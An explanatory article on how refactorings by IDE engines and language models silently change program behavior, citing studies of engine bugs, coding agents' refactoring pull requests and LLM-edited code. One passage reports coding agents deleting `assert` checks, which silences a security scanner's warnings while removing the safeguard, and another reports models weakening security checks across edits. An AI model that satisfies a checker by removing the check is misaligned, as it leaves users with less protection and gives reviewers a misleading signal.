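Upgrading the language can also break unchanged code. Microsoft warns that in C# 14 an existing call such as `array.Contains(num)` can bind to a different `Contains` method, and some programs then fail at run time. In another case, described by JetBrains, the compiler picks a new overload for unchanged code that passes an array of strings, and the code throws an exception.

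Overload capture breaks the rule that every name must refer to the same declaration before and after a refactoring. A tool that applies this rule can therefore detect overload capture, but only for calls in the code it analyzes.

### Callers that no search finds

According to OpenJDK's guide, an incompatible change to a method is mainly a matter of coordination if a team knows every caller. For a library as widely used as Java's own, finding every affected program is impractical. Any published package has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found potential breaking changes in 6.72% of coding agents' refactoring patches in Python projects, compared with 4.36% of people's.

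Some uses of a class inside the project don't look like calls. For example, a settings file might contain the line `report.class = shop.MonthlyReport`, which the program reads to load the class by reflection. If a tool renames `MonthlyReport` but doesn't update the settings file, the code still compiles. The program then fails when somebody requests the report or, if it has a fallback for missing classes, silently produces a default report.

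Reflection can also make a program depend on the full list of a class's methods. OpenJDK gives the hypothetical example of a badly behaved program that looks up the public methods of a library class and throws an exception if it finds an unexpected one, so even adding a public method would break it. Changes to internal code, such as private methods, can break programs that reach it by reflection. Microsoft generally allows such changes in .NET, but it may refuse one if many customers depend on the old form.

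With dependency injection, a framework creates the program's objects and passes them to one another, so the source may contain no call to a class's constructor. Spring, a Java framework, normally uses type to choose which object to pass. If two database connections named `orders` and `archive` both have the required type, Spring can choose the one whose name matches the constructor's parameter. Renaming the parameter from `orders` to `db` then leaves Spring without a match, and the application fails to start. Renaming it to `archive` would silently connect the class to the other database.

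Test frameworks use names in a similar way. By default, pytest, a common Python framework, runs only functions whose names begin with `test`. If a tool renames `test_refund` to `check_refund`, pytest silently stops running it, and the remaining tests still pass.

### A renamed field in JSON

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange and store data, in which each value has a name. Jackson normally takes these names from the Java source. Deleuze (2025), in *Introducing Jackson 3 support in Spring*, uses a record, a simple Java class for holding data, which looks like this when cut to three fields:

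```java
public record User(String firstname, String lastname, String email) { }
```

For a user called Marcel Martin, Jackson produces the following output (with an invented address):

```json
{ "firstname": "Marcel", "lastname": "Martin", "email": "marcel@example.org" }
```

Suppose a programmer renames `firstname` to `givenName`. The refactoring engine correctly updates every use in the Java code, and the project compiles. But the program now produces this:

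```json
{ "givenName": "Marcel", "lastname": "Martin", "email": "marcel@example.org" }
```

A web page or another company's server may still look for `firstname`. Some receivers reject a message that contains an unfamiliar name. Others ignore the unfamiliar name, as the sample code in Pricefx's guide configures Jackson to do. These receivers store a user with no first name and report no error.

The rename also causes a problem when the program reads stored data, because it now looks for `givenName`, but records saved before the edit contain `firstname`. A test that writes a `User` to JSON and reads it back would not expose either fault, because both steps use the new name. The test would have to compare the output with a saved copy from before the edit.

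The programmer can keep the old name in the JSON output by declaring the field as `@JsonProperty("firstname") String givenName`. The JSON then does not change, so the edit is a refactoring in the strict sense.

The output can also change even when every field keeps its name. Deleuze notes that Jackson 3 by default writes dates as text, where Jackson 2 wrote numbers, and sorts fields alphabetically. A codemod that migrates a project to Jackson 3 could update all the code correctly and still change what the program sends. Deleuze adds that applications may have to migrate their stored data or restore the old defaults.

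### Why Python reports these errors late

Python does not check a call against the function's parameters when it loads a file, because it looks up names only while the program runs. If an edit adds a required parameter, an error handler that still calls the function the old way fails only when that error occurs, possibly in production.

Sometimes the call runs without an error. Python callers can pass arguments by name, so renaming a parameter can break them:

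```python
def connect(host, timeout=30, **options):    # renamed to timeout_seconds
    ...

connect("db1", timeout=5)
```

`**options` collects any named arguments that match no other parameter. After the renaming, the 5 ends up in `options`, so `connect` uses its default of 30 seconds. Without `**options`, Python would raise a `TypeError` at the call. JavaScript is even more permissive. It allows calls with too few arguments and treats the missing ones as `undefined`.

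Changed return types can pass unnoticed too:

```python
def allowed_users():
    return ["anna", "bob"]       # changed to: return "anna,bob"

"ann" in allowed_users()         # before: False    after: True
```

Python's `in` looks for a whole item in a list but for a run of characters in text. Because "anna,bob" contains "ann", a check meant to keep out unknown users now lets one in. Type checkers, which analyze Python code without running it, can find some signature errors if programmers have annotated the code with types, but they would accept this line because `in` is valid for both lists and text.

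### Which refactorings break tests

Kashiwa and colleagues used tests as an example of callers that nobody has updated. In eight Java projects, they took each commit that contained a refactoring and ran the previous commit's tests against the new code. They recorded which lines each test executed and discarded tests that several refactorings affected. They inspected every break by hand to confirm its cause.

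The researchers ran 615,196 test methods. Of the 5,478 that a single refactoring affected, 132 no longer compiled, and three compiled but failed. They repeated the refactorings behind these 135 broken tests in the 2021 versions of IntelliJ IDEA and Eclipse to see whether their refactoring engines would have updated the tests correctly.

| Refactoring | Tests affected | Did not compile | Failed | Breaks the engines prevented |
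|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename Class | 32 | 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Rename Attribute (a field) | 125 | 33 | 0 | 33 of 33 |
| Rename Method | 276 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
| Move Class | 567 | 41 | 0 | 41 of 41 |
| Add Parameter | 195 | 13 | 2 | 0 of 15 |
| Change Return Type | 498 | 7 | 1 | 0 of 8 |
| Change Parameter Type | 301 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

The engines prevented every break caused by renaming and moving because the table of names determines the correct edit. But adding a parameter requires a new value at each call, and the engines let the user enter only one value for all calls. In one case, the correct value in the main code was a variable called `attributes`. The engine also inserted `attributes` into a test that had no such variable, so the test did not compile. The developers had passed `null`, Java's marker for "no value", in that test, as they did in 11 of the 15 Add Parameter breaks.

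A language model could choose a different value for each call. But a wrong value of the right type would compile, so the failure would be harder to notice than the engine's.

The low number of failed tests is weak evidence that silent changes are rare. Developers usually run their tests before committing, so many faulty edits would never have reached the project's history. The study also counts only faults that a test exposed.

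### Public methods that language models remove

In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) looked for signature changes in code that language models had refactored. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 each refactor the same 450 Java files from 15 open-source systems, producing 1,350 outputs. Their system, also called REFINE, first runs a program that finds code smells, which are patterns that suggest code is hard to maintain. It then gives the model the file, a list of smells to remove and the public interface to preserve. Finally, it compares the old and new files.

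Public method signatures failed this comparison in 118 outputs, or 8.7%. Gemini accounted for 62 of these, GPT-5.5 for 30 and Opus for 26. In a separate count, models removed public methods in 146 cases, 71 of them from Gemini. Gemini also deleted the most code overall, which may explain part of the difference.

On 150 of the files, the researchers compared REFINE with a simple prompt that asked the same models to reduce the code smells and preserve public interfaces. The simple prompt led to 112 removal cases in 450 outputs, compared with 46 for REFINE, so telling the models to preserve the interface was not enough by itself. The comparison does not show which part of REFINE helped, because the two setups differed in several ways.

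One of the study's other checks looks unreliable. It flagged lost assertions or failure calls in exactly 193 files for each of the three models, but in none of the outputs from the simple prompt. Models with such different editing styles are unlikely to produce identical totals, so the check may be detecting an effect of REFINE's own processing.

The signature counts are more plausible, but they measure risk rather than breakage. Waseem and colleagues did not compile the edited projects, run their tests or look for callers. A removed method may have had no callers, or dozens in other files that the model never received. Comparing signatures would also miss a method that kept its signature but produced different results.

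## How do moved or simplified statements lose edge cases?

An edit can change whether, when or how often a statement runs, even if every name and signature stays correct. Many statements matter only in edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list, a missing value or a failed network request. A guard is a condition that keeps code from running on inputs it can't handle.

In the Java line `if (n != 0) average = total / n;`, the guard prevents a division by zero. If a programmer moves the division above the `if` and stores its result in a variable, the program gives the same answer for every `n` except 0, where it now stops with an exception.

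More generally, suppose an edit moves an expression *e* in front of its guard *g*, and nothing between the two positions affects the value of *e*. The program used to evaluate *e* only on inputs *x* for which *g(x)* is true, but now it evaluates *e* on every input that reaches that point. The two versions can differ only if

*g(x)* is false, and evaluating *e* on *x* throws an exception, has a side effect or never finishes.

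A test suite without such an input will pass.

### An array element read too early

Extract Method moves a selected block of code into a new method and puts a call in its place. Gheyi and colleagues describe a bug in IntelliJ IDEA's version of this refactoring. It appears when a programmer extracts the `if` statement from a method like this one:

```java
void report() {                             // before
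    Object[] items = {};
    boolean verbose = false;
    if (verbose) System.out.println(items[0]);
    else         System.out.println("ok");
}
```

`items` is an empty array and `verbose` is false, so Java skips the line that reads `items[0]` and prints "ok". IntelliJ IDEA produces code of this form:

```java
void report() {                             // after
    Object[] items = {};
    boolean verbose = false;
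    show(verbose, items[0]);
}
void show(boolean verbose, Object first) {
    if (verbose) System.out.println(first);
    else         System.out.println("ok");
}
```

The new method `show` still contains the guard, but Java evaluates a call's arguments before it enters the method, so it reads `items[0]` before it checks `verbose`. The array is empty, so the program stops with an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException`.

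The bug requires an option called "Fold parameters". JetBrains' *Extract Method Refactoring Improved in IntelliJ IDEA 14.1* explains the option with this line:

```java
if (args[i] != null) System.out.println(args[i]);
```

The line uses the array `args` and the index `i` only to get `args[i]`, so IntelliJ IDEA gives the extracted method a single parameter, `str`, and passes `args[i]` as its value. This is safe because the condition reads `args[i]`, so the original code always evaluates it. In the faulty example, only one branch reads `items[0]`. Before folding an expression that might fail, a tool could check that the original code always evaluates it. If not, the tool could avoid the bug by passing the whole array and leaving `items[0]` behind the guard.

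The fault is fairly easy to see in a program this small, but Gheyi and colleagues report that experienced IntelliJ IDEA developers did not understand the change in behavior from the first bug report. In a large program, the array would probably have elements in most runs, so the edit would seem to work.

### One variable for several expressions

Extract Local Variable stores the value of an expression in a new variable and uses the variable wherever the expression appeared. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated Approach to Extracting Local Variables*, show how this goes wrong in a method that contains `pattern.length()` several times. A shortened version is:

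```java
if (pattern == null || pattern.length() > MAX_LEN) return null;
while (i + 1 < pattern.length()) { ... }
pattern = "Default_" + pattern;
while (j < pattern.length()) { ... }
```

When asked to replace every occurrence, IntelliJ IDEA and versions of Eclipse before 4.26 produced this:

```java
int length = pattern.length();
if (pattern == null || length > MAX_LEN) return null;
while (i + 1 < length) { ... }
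pattern = "Default_" + pattern;
while (j < length) { ... }
```

Java's `||` skips its right side if the left side is true, so the original never called `length()` on a missing pattern. The new first line does, so the method now throws an exception for a missing pattern instead of returning `null`. The last loop can also stop eight characters early without any error, because the third line of the original makes the pattern eight characters longer but `length` keeps the old value.

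To find the causes of such faults, Chi and colleagues applied the tools to repeated expressions in six open-source Java projects and inspected a sample of the cases where the results differed. They classified 273 faulty extractions made by Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA or both.

| Cause | Faulty extractions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the value early can throw an exception | 46 (16.8%) | Calling a method on `u` before checking that `u` exists |
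| The value changes between uses | 118 (43.2%) | Reusing the size of a list after adding to it |
| The expression has a side effect | 109 (39.9%) | Calling a method that reads the next character |

The list example comes from Joda, a Java library for dates and times. A method checks the size of a list of rules, adds a rule if the size is zero, and then returns the last rule, at position size − 1. After the extraction, the method calculates the size once and stores it in a variable. If the list has rules, the result is the same. If it is empty, the variable still holds 0 after the method adds a rule, so the method tries to read the element at position −1, which does not exist.

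In the last row of the table, calling the method twice returns two successive characters. Storing the result of one call and using it twice gives the same character both times and leaves the program one character behind for the rest of the text.

A tool that refuses to extract any call that changes the program's state would reject some safe extractions. Chi and colleagues give the example of `getInstance()`, which creates a shared object the first time the program calls it and returns that same object afterwards, so calling it five times has the same effect as calling it once. To tell such a method from one that reads the next character, the tool has to analyze the method's body and any methods it calls.

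Programmers encounter these faults less often than the sample suggests, because the researchers chose expressions at random and deliberately looked at disagreements between tools. When they repeated 253 extractions that developers had actually made, Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA broke the same 19.

### One changed word in a loop

A refactoring engine normally moves a block by copying its text, whereas a language model often regenerates the text and can change a word. In 2025, this caused an outage at sketch.dev, which makes an AI coding tool. Schneier (2025) recounts in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* that a language model changed `break` to `continue` while moving a block from one file to another during a refactoring. A person reviewed the change before it went into production.

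A Python loop with the same fault looks like this:

```python
while True:
    page, error = fetch(cursor)
    if error:
        # log the error and continue with what we have
        log(error)
        break                    # after the move: continue
    items.extend(page.items)
    if page.next is None:
        break
    cursor = page.next
```

The loop fetches a long list one page at a time. If a request fails, `break` ends the loop, and the program carries on with the items it already has. `continue` returns to the top of the loop with `cursor` unchanged, so the program sends the same request again. A brief network fault might clear after a few attempts, but a lasting one keeps the program in the loop forever, writing an error to the log each time. The two versions behave identically as long as every request succeeds.

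At sketch.dev, the endless loop crashed the system. The comment above the original `break` mentioned continuing, in the sense of carrying on despite the error. The model may have changed `break` to `continue` to match the comment, and the comment may have made the change look right to the reviewer, but both explanations are conjecture. Moved code is hard to review anyway, because a diff usually shows the old block as deleted in one file and the new block as added in another, so the reviewer has to compare them word by word to find the difference.

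Schneier, a security expert, calls the outage a failure of processing integrity and thinks the general problem is much harder to solve than this case. According to a reader's comment under the post, the developers responded by letting the model copy and paste code instead of retyping what it moves.

### Early returns and exceptions

Moving a `return` can do more damage than changing a `break`. This Python function lets only administrators delete files:

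```python
def delete_file(user, path):         # before
    if not user.is_admin:
        return "denied"
    os.remove(path)
    return "deleted"
```

Suppose somebody extracts the permission check into its own function:

```python
def check(user):                     # after
    if not user.is_admin:
        return "denied"

def delete_file(user, path):
    check(user)
    os.remove(path)
    return "deleted"
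```

The check's code is unchanged, but its `return` now exits only `check`. `delete_file` ignores the result and deletes the file for everyone. A test that logs in as an administrator would still pass. To keep the old behavior, `delete_file` would have to stop when `check` returns "denied".

Exception handlers depend on position in a similar way:

```python
try:
    count = int(text)
except ValueError:
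    count = 0
save(count)
```

A refactoring might move `save(count)` up into the `try` block, directly below the conversion, to tidy the code. For the text "12", both versions save 12. For "abc", the original saves 0, but the new version saves nothing because the exception skips the rest of the block. The new version would also catch a `ValueError` from `save` and hide a failure that the original reported.

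Moving a Python import from inside a function to the top of the file makes the imported module's code run earlier, because Python runs that code when a program first imports the module. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, found coding agents reordering imports in this direction to satisfy a style checker. They point out that a programmer may have delayed an import on purpose, to postpone slow setup or because two modules import each other. If two modules import each other, moving the import can stop the program from starting.

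### Zero, empty text and missing values

Simplifying a condition can go wrong even if nothing moves. This Python function returns a user's saved setting, or a default if the user has never saved one:

```python
def setting(saved, default):         # before
    if saved is None:
        return default
    return saved

def setting(saved, default):         # after
    return saved or default
```

The shorter version is common in Python, but `or` returns the default whenever the value on its left counts as false, which includes zero and empty values as well as `None`.

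| Saved value | Default | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | `3` | `3` | `3` |
| `5` | `3` | `5` | `5` |
| `0` | `3` | `0` | `3` |
| `False` | `True` | `False` | `True` |
| `""` | `"Kind regards"` | `""` | `"Kind regards"` |
| `[]` | `["admin"]` | `[]` | `["admin"]` |

A user who sets the number of retries to 0 gets three retries, and one who deletes an email signature gets the default signature back. The two versions give different results for `False`, any zero, empty text, empty collections and any object whose class makes it count as false, unless the default is the same value. The text `"0"` is unaffected because it is not empty.

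A programmer testing this function would naturally try a saved value and a missing one, and both tests would pass. Differential fuzzing, which compares two versions of the code on many generated inputs, would probably try a zero or an empty string early.

Other simplifications preserve behavior in edge cases. In an example from Almukhtar and colleagues, a loop added `path` to a list `frequency` times, and a coding agent replaced it with a single call, `extend([path] * frequency)`. If `frequency` is zero or negative, the loop adds nothing. The call also adds nothing, because multiplying a Python list by zero or a negative number gives an empty list.

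Their study also describes an agent replacing a long chain of `elif` tests on an action's name with a dictionary that maps each name to a piece of code. This is a standard improvement, and it works for every valid name. But a malformed message might supply a list instead of a name. In Python, comparing a list with a string gives `False`, so the old chain would move on to its next test, whereas looking up a list in a dictionary raises a `TypeError`. The study does not report such a failure, which could occur only if nothing checks the message first.

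### Numbers at their limits

The formula `low + (high - low) / 2` finds the midpoint between two array positions. Someone who doesn't know why it is written this way may shorten it to the algebraically equal `(low + high) / 2`. In Java, an `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647. With `low` at 1,500,000,000 and `high` at 2,000,000,000, the original gives 1,750,000,000, but the sum in the shorter version exceeds the limit and wraps around, giving −397,483,648. Python's integers have no such limit, so the equivalent edit is safe there.

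Comparisons of decimal numbers have an edge case of their own:

```java
if (!(reading < limit)) alarm();     // before
if (reading >= limit)   alarm();     // after
```

The two conditions agree for all ordinary numbers but differ for NaN ("not a number"), a special value produced by faulty calculations such as 0.0 divided by 0.0. Java treats every `<` or `>=` comparison with NaN as false, so the original sounds the alarm for a NaN reading but the simplified version does not.

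### When the lost edge case is a security check

Security checks are especially easy to lose this way because they have no effect on legitimate users. It is unclear how often refactoring removes them, because most available studies count changed code or tool warnings and do not test whether a check still works.

In the REFINE experiment, Waseem and colleagues found that 163 of the 1,350 refactored Java files (12.1%) failed a comparison of conditional constructs, and 70 (5.2%) failed one for exception handling. Some of these files may have lost a guard, but others may only have lost a redundant condition, which is a normal result of refactoring.

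Almukhtar and colleagues studied 438 refactoring pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents made in Python projects. They ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security problems, on 2,528 files before and after the edits. The number of findings rose in 4.7% of the files and fell in 3.5%. Most new findings were risky coding habits rather than serious vulnerabilities.

An edit can reduce the number of Bandit warnings by removing a useful check. Bandit warns about `assert` statements, such as `assert amount > 0`, because Python skips them in optimized mode. The proper fix is to replace the `assert` with an `if` that raises an exception. Deleting the line also silences the warning, but it removes the check in every mode. Among 100 cases that the researchers chose for their large drops in warnings, they recorded 16 deletions of an `assert` and only four replacements with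 a proper check. They did not establish how many of the deleted lines had been necessary, and a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common such deletions are.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that language models remove safeguards. They asked GPT-4o to improve programs over ten rounds, in 96 chains of edits. In 43.7% of the chains, the final program had more vulnerabilities than the original. When they explicitly asked for stronger security, the figure was still 28.6%.

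The researchers also looked for what they call latent security degradation, in which an edit deletes a validation function or weakens exception handling but triggers no warning from a static analyzer, a tool that examines code without running it. This happened in 12.5% of cases without any protection. When they added a static analyzer to reject edits that introduced new vulnerabilities, the rate rose to 20.8%. They argue that analyzers look for known dangerous patterns, and a deleted check may not leave one. This explains why the analyzer missed these edits, but not why the rate rose.

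These results apply only loosely to refactoring because the edits were also meant to improve functionality and performance, so some changes in behavior were intentional. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the count of latent problems relied on another language model's review of the code.

For refactoring by people, the evidence points to a weaker link. *Rubbing salt in the wound* (Iannone et al., 2023) examined 103 commits that had contributed to known vulnerabilities in nine projects. Of these, 34 contained a refactoring, which is only 0.44% of the 7,708 commits with refactorings in the same projects. The paper concluded that refactoring usually accompanied the cause rather than being the cause.

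One of their examples is a commit labeled "UI code refactoring" in Conversations, a chat app for Android. It led to a vulnerability that let another app add text to a user's draft message. The commit had added a new method, `appendText()`, without an adequate check, rather than removing a check from existing code.

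## How often do conventional refactoring tools break programs?

Researchers found many of the engine bugs described so far by deliberately looking for them. These examples show how an engine can fail but not how often it does. Researchers have measured reliability both by counting the distinct bugs in an engine and by counting how many attempted refactorings fail.

A bug count can't be converted into a failure rate, because a single bug, meaning a defect in the engine's own code, can affect many refactorings or hardly any. If one engine has 100 bugs that each affect one refactoring in 100,000, and another has a single bug that affects one in 50, the first fails in about 0.1% of attempts and the second in 2%. Bug counts also rise as people search harder, and failure rates depend on which programs they try.

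Both numbers depend on what the researchers check. If they only compile the edited programs, they will miss every silent behavior change.

### Bug hunting with generated programs

In *Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines* (2007), Daniel, Dig and colleagues looked for bugs that Eclipse 3.2's more than 2,600 refactoring tests had missed. They wrote generators that produced thousands of small Java programs, such as classes that use a field in many different ways, and ran Eclipse's and NetBeans' refactorings on them. They checked whether the engine crashed, whether the result compiled, whether reversing the edit restored the original, and whether both engines produced the same code.

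Comparing the engines exposed a fault that the compiler could not detect. NetBeans' version of Encapsulate Field skipped a parenthesized use of the field. The program still worked, but if a programmer later added a check to the field's new access method, that use would bypass the check.

Mongiovi and Gheyi report in *Scaling Testing of Refactoring Engines* that this approach eventually found 21 bugs in Eclipse and 24 in NetBeans. Of the Eclipse bugs, 17 caused compile errors, three left the edit incomplete, and only one changed behavior. Daniel and colleagues did not run the programs before and after each edit, so they were unlikely to notice silent changes.

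Soares and colleagues added that step by generating tests and running them on both versions. Their program generator produces every program within set limits, such as a maximum number of classes and methods. It made 153,444 programs, about 69% of which compiled. The researchers used them to test 29 refactorings: ten in Eclipse, nine in NetBeans and ten in JRRT, an experimental engine whose developers used formal methods to make its edits more reliable. They found 120 bugs that they judged distinct.

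| Engine | Bugs causing compile errors | Bugs changing behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse 3.7 | 16 | 18 |
| NetBeans 7.0.1 | 29 | 22 |
| JRRT, 2010 version | 11 | 13 |
| JRRT, 2011 version | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 63 |

The 2011 version of JRRT fixed bugs that the researchers had reported in the 2010 version. Compile errors almost disappeared, but ten bugs that changed program behavior remained. JRRT's developers assume that the engine has access to the whole program, so they set aside four of the 11 bugs in the new version. That assumption does not hold for a library with outside callers.

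These results also show that a few bugs can cause many failures. Eclipse's Push Down Method produced 1,267 programs that did not compile. Soares and colleagues grouped them by error message and traced them all to two bugs.

Dividing the failures by the number of generated programs would not give a useful failure rate. The researchers steered the generator toward overriding, overloading and hidden fields because earlier bugs had involved them, so the programs are harder to refactor than ordinary code. They are otherwise much simpler, since most have fewer than 15 lines and each method has only a single `return` statement. The generator also leaves out inner classes, interfaces and static methods. These programs therefore could not have exposed the Make Static bug, which needs an anonymous class, or any fault that depends on the order of statements.

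Mongiovi and Gheyi later extended the generator and tested 28 refactorings in Eclipse and JRRT with 294,648 programs. They found 119 bugs, of which 49 caused compile errors, 17 changed behavior, and 35 made the tool reject a safe refactoring. The other 18 produced working code that did not match the definition of the refactoring. In one of these, JRRT moved a method into a subclass and deleted another subclass with the same name from a different package.

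They also ran their checks on the example programs in the engines' test suites and found 31 more bugs, two of which changed program behavior. The engines' developers already had programs that triggered these bugs but, Mongiovi and Gheyi suggest, may have lacked an automatic check to detect them.

### Failure rates on real projects

In *Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects*, Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues (2013) estimated how often refactorings fail in ordinary code. They had Eclipse 4.2 apply refactorings at many places in five open-source Java projects, including the testing framework JUnit and the search library Lucene, and in three open-source C libraries. Of these attempts, 1.4% failed in Java and 7.5% in C. The researchers traced the failures to 77 new bugs in the Java engine and 43 in the C engine, but still judged both engines relatively reliable.

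Of the 43 C bugs, 24 were in Extract Function, the C version of Extract Method. One likely reason for the higher failure rate in C is its preprocessor, which rewrites the source text before the compiler reads it. The engine therefore has to edit the programmer's original text, which can differ from the text the compiler checks.

An attempt counted as a failure if something went wrong during the refactoring or if the project no longer compiled. Any other attempt counted as a success, even if the program now behaved differently, so the two rates leave out silent behavior changes. They mainly measure failures that a programmer would notice at once and could undo.

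The same approach could reveal some silent changes if researchers also ran each project's tests. FernUniversität in Hagen's *The Refactoring Tool Tester* applies refactorings throughout large open-source projects, then checks the results with the compiler and the projects' own unit tests.

Another limitation is that a program chose where to refactor. Programmers refactor where the edit would improve the code, and these places may be easier or harder for an engine than average. Chi and colleagues avoided both limitations by repeating 253 real extractions of local variables. Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA broke 19 of them, or 7.5%. This is more than five times the Java rate that Gligoric and colleagues measured, but it covers only one refactoring, which is unusually sensitive to side effects.

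### Bugs that users reported

Bug reports show which faults affect programmers in their daily work. Wang and colleagues read 1,651 reports from Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans for *Towards Understanding Refactoring Engine Bugs* (2024; journal version 2026). They kept 518 distinct bugs that the engines' developers had fixed and whose reports included a program that triggered them.

| Symptom | Eclipse | IntelliJ IDEA | NetBeans | Total |
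|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 88 | 114 | 40 | 242 |
| Engine crash | 82 | 14 | 10 | 106 |
| Behavior change | 23 | 33 | 10 | 66 |
| Edit missing or incomplete | 9 | 10 | 5 | 24 |
| Wrong warning message | 9 | 14 | 0 | 23 |
| Damaged or outdated comments | 7 | 12 | 3 | 22 |
| Unnecessary changes | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| Refactoring not offered | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Other | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Behavior changes make up 13% of these bugs, compared with more than half of those that Soares and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from the generated programs, which concentrate on inheritance and overloading. Users are also much more likely to report a compile error or a crash, because they see it immediately and know which tool caused it. The true share is therefore probably higher than 13%.

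Extracting code accounts for 149 of the bugs, inlining for 88, moving for 80 and renaming for 49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first three lead the list partly because programmers use them often and partly because they have to work in many complicated situations. The counts don't show how much each reason contributes, because nobody recorded how often users ran each refactoring.

### Root causes

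Wang and colleagues needed both the bug report and the fix to identify what was wrong inside the refactoring engines. They had both for 326 bugs, 122 from Eclipse and 204 from IntelliJ IDEA.

| Root cause | All bugs | Compile errors | Behavior changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect transformation | 165 | 80 | 21 |
| Incorrect precondition check | 62 | 28 | 9 |
| Incorrect flow analysis | 51 | 27 | 6 |
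| Incorrect type resolution | 35 | 14 | 7 |
| Misread selection | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An incorrect transformation means that the engine wrote the wrong code. For example, Inline Method in a 2023 version of Eclipse made this change:

```java
public synchronized void setFlag() {     // before
    flag = true;
    notify();
}
public void caller() { setFlag(); }

public void caller() {                   // after
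    flag = true;
    notify();
}
```

The keyword `synchronized` makes a thread hold the object's lock while it runs the method, so two threads can't run it on the same object at once. Eclipse copied the body of the method but dropped the lock. In this program, the mistake normally causes an exception, because Java allows only a thread that holds the lock to call `notify()`. If the method only set the flag, the edited program would lose this protection without raising an error.

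Flow analysis works out which statements can run and which variables they need. When a programmer extracted a line from an `else` branch that could never run, IntelliJ IDEA skipped the branch in its analysis, so it missed a variable the line used and created a method without the necessary parameter. Type resolution, which works out the type of each expression, failed in Eclipse 4.11 for variables declared with `var`, whose types Java infers.

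Faulty precondition checks caused only nine of the 43 behavior changes in this group, so better checks alone would not have prevented most of them. *Code Transformation Issues in Move-Instance-Method Refactorings* (Kim, Batory and Gligoric, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the refactoring that moves a method from one class to another. It lists 20 preconditions for this refactoring and reports that Eclipse checked 18, Oracle JDeveloper 11, IntelliJ IDEA nine and NetBeans eight. All four tools could still change a program's behavior when every check passed.

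One cause is the order in which Java evaluates a call. Suppose a programmer moves the method `pay` from a class `Account` to a class `Shop`:

```java
readAccount().pay(readShop());     // before
readShop().pay(readAccount());     // after
```

Java evaluates the expression to the left of the dot first, so the edited line calls `readShop()` before `readAccount()`. If each method reads the next line of the same file, the program now swaps the account's name and the shop's name.

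Kim, Batory and Gligoric had reported 25 Eclipse bugs in this refactoring since 2012. Of these, 15 changed the program's behavior and 10 caused compile errors. Eclipse's developers had fixed only six, so a sample of fixed bugs, such as the one Wang and colleagues used, would leave out the other 19.

### Language features and settings that trigger bugs

Wang and colleagues identified a trigger in the program in 270 reports. Lambda expressions (short functions without a name) were involved in 39 of them, and generics (which let one class or method work with many types) in 38. Inner and anonymous classes together accounted for 34. Annotations (markers beginning with `@` that give instructions to compilers and frameworks) were involved in 29, and enums (types with a fixed list of values) in 27.

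In one of the annotation bugs, Eclipse moved a method to a subclass together with its `@Override` marker, which tells the compiler that the method replaces an inherited one. After the move, the method no longer replaced anything, so the program did not compile.

Wang and colleagues conclude that programs with such features are more likely to trigger bugs, but their counts don't establish this. Lambda expressions and generics are common in modern Java and would appear in many reports even if they didn't make bugs more likely. Measuring the added risk would require comparing failure rates for code with and without each feature.

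Users can encounter these bugs under default settings. Only 15 of the 518 reports mention changing an engine's options, so Wang and colleagues classify the other 97.1% as occurring under default settings. Some users may have changed an option without mentioning it, but the conclusion would hold unless a very large share of them had.

### Finding new bugs with old reports

Different engines often make the same mistake. Of the 77 Java bugs that Gligoric and colleagues found in Eclipse, 26 also occurred in IntelliJ IDEA and 24 in NetBeans. Wang and colleagues used this overlap to look for new bugs in the 2024 versions of all three engines. For the ten most error-prone refactorings that the engines share, they took the programs from old bug reports about each engine and tried them in the other two.

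The researchers found 130 new bugs: 13 in Eclipse, 34 in IntelliJ IDEA and 83 in NetBeans. NetBeans had by far the fewest bugs in the collection of user reports, with 69, probably because it has fewer users. The new counts are not a fair ranking either, because the researchers tested NetBeans with the reports from Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA, the two largest sets, which gave it more chances to fail. Still, 83 is enough to support their view that NetBeans is the least reliable of the three.

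When they wrote the paper, the researchers had submitted 21 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed ten and fixed seven of those. JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA, declined to fix one that silently changes behavior. The original program calls a method four times, and each call increases a counter, so it prints "hello:1" to "hello:4". After IntelliJ IDEA stores the result of one call in a variable and reuses it, the program prints "hello:1" four times. JetBrains replied that if a user chooses to replace all occurrences, "it is the user's responsibility to decide whether it is safe or not". Eclipse's developers had treated the same fault as a bug and added an analysis of side effects. Bug counts therefore depend partly on which faults each tool's developers accept as bugs.

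Language models have made this kind of search easier to automate. Wang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM*, had a model create test programs from old bug reports and found 18 more bugs in Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA. In *Cross-Refactoring-Type Test Program Migration for Refactoring Engines*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues present EngineTest, which uses a language model to turn a report about one refactoring into a program that could trigger the same mistake in another. An engine that misses a shadowed name in Rename, for example, may also miss it in Extract Method. EngineTest then compares the results of several engines and uses a model to look for inconsistencies.

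EngineTest found 85 previously unknown bugs in Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, in refactorings for Java, C, C++ and Python. The tools' makers have confirmed 30 of them. So widely used engines still contain many unreported bugs, even after two decades of automated testing. These searches don't measure how often programmers encounter these bugs.

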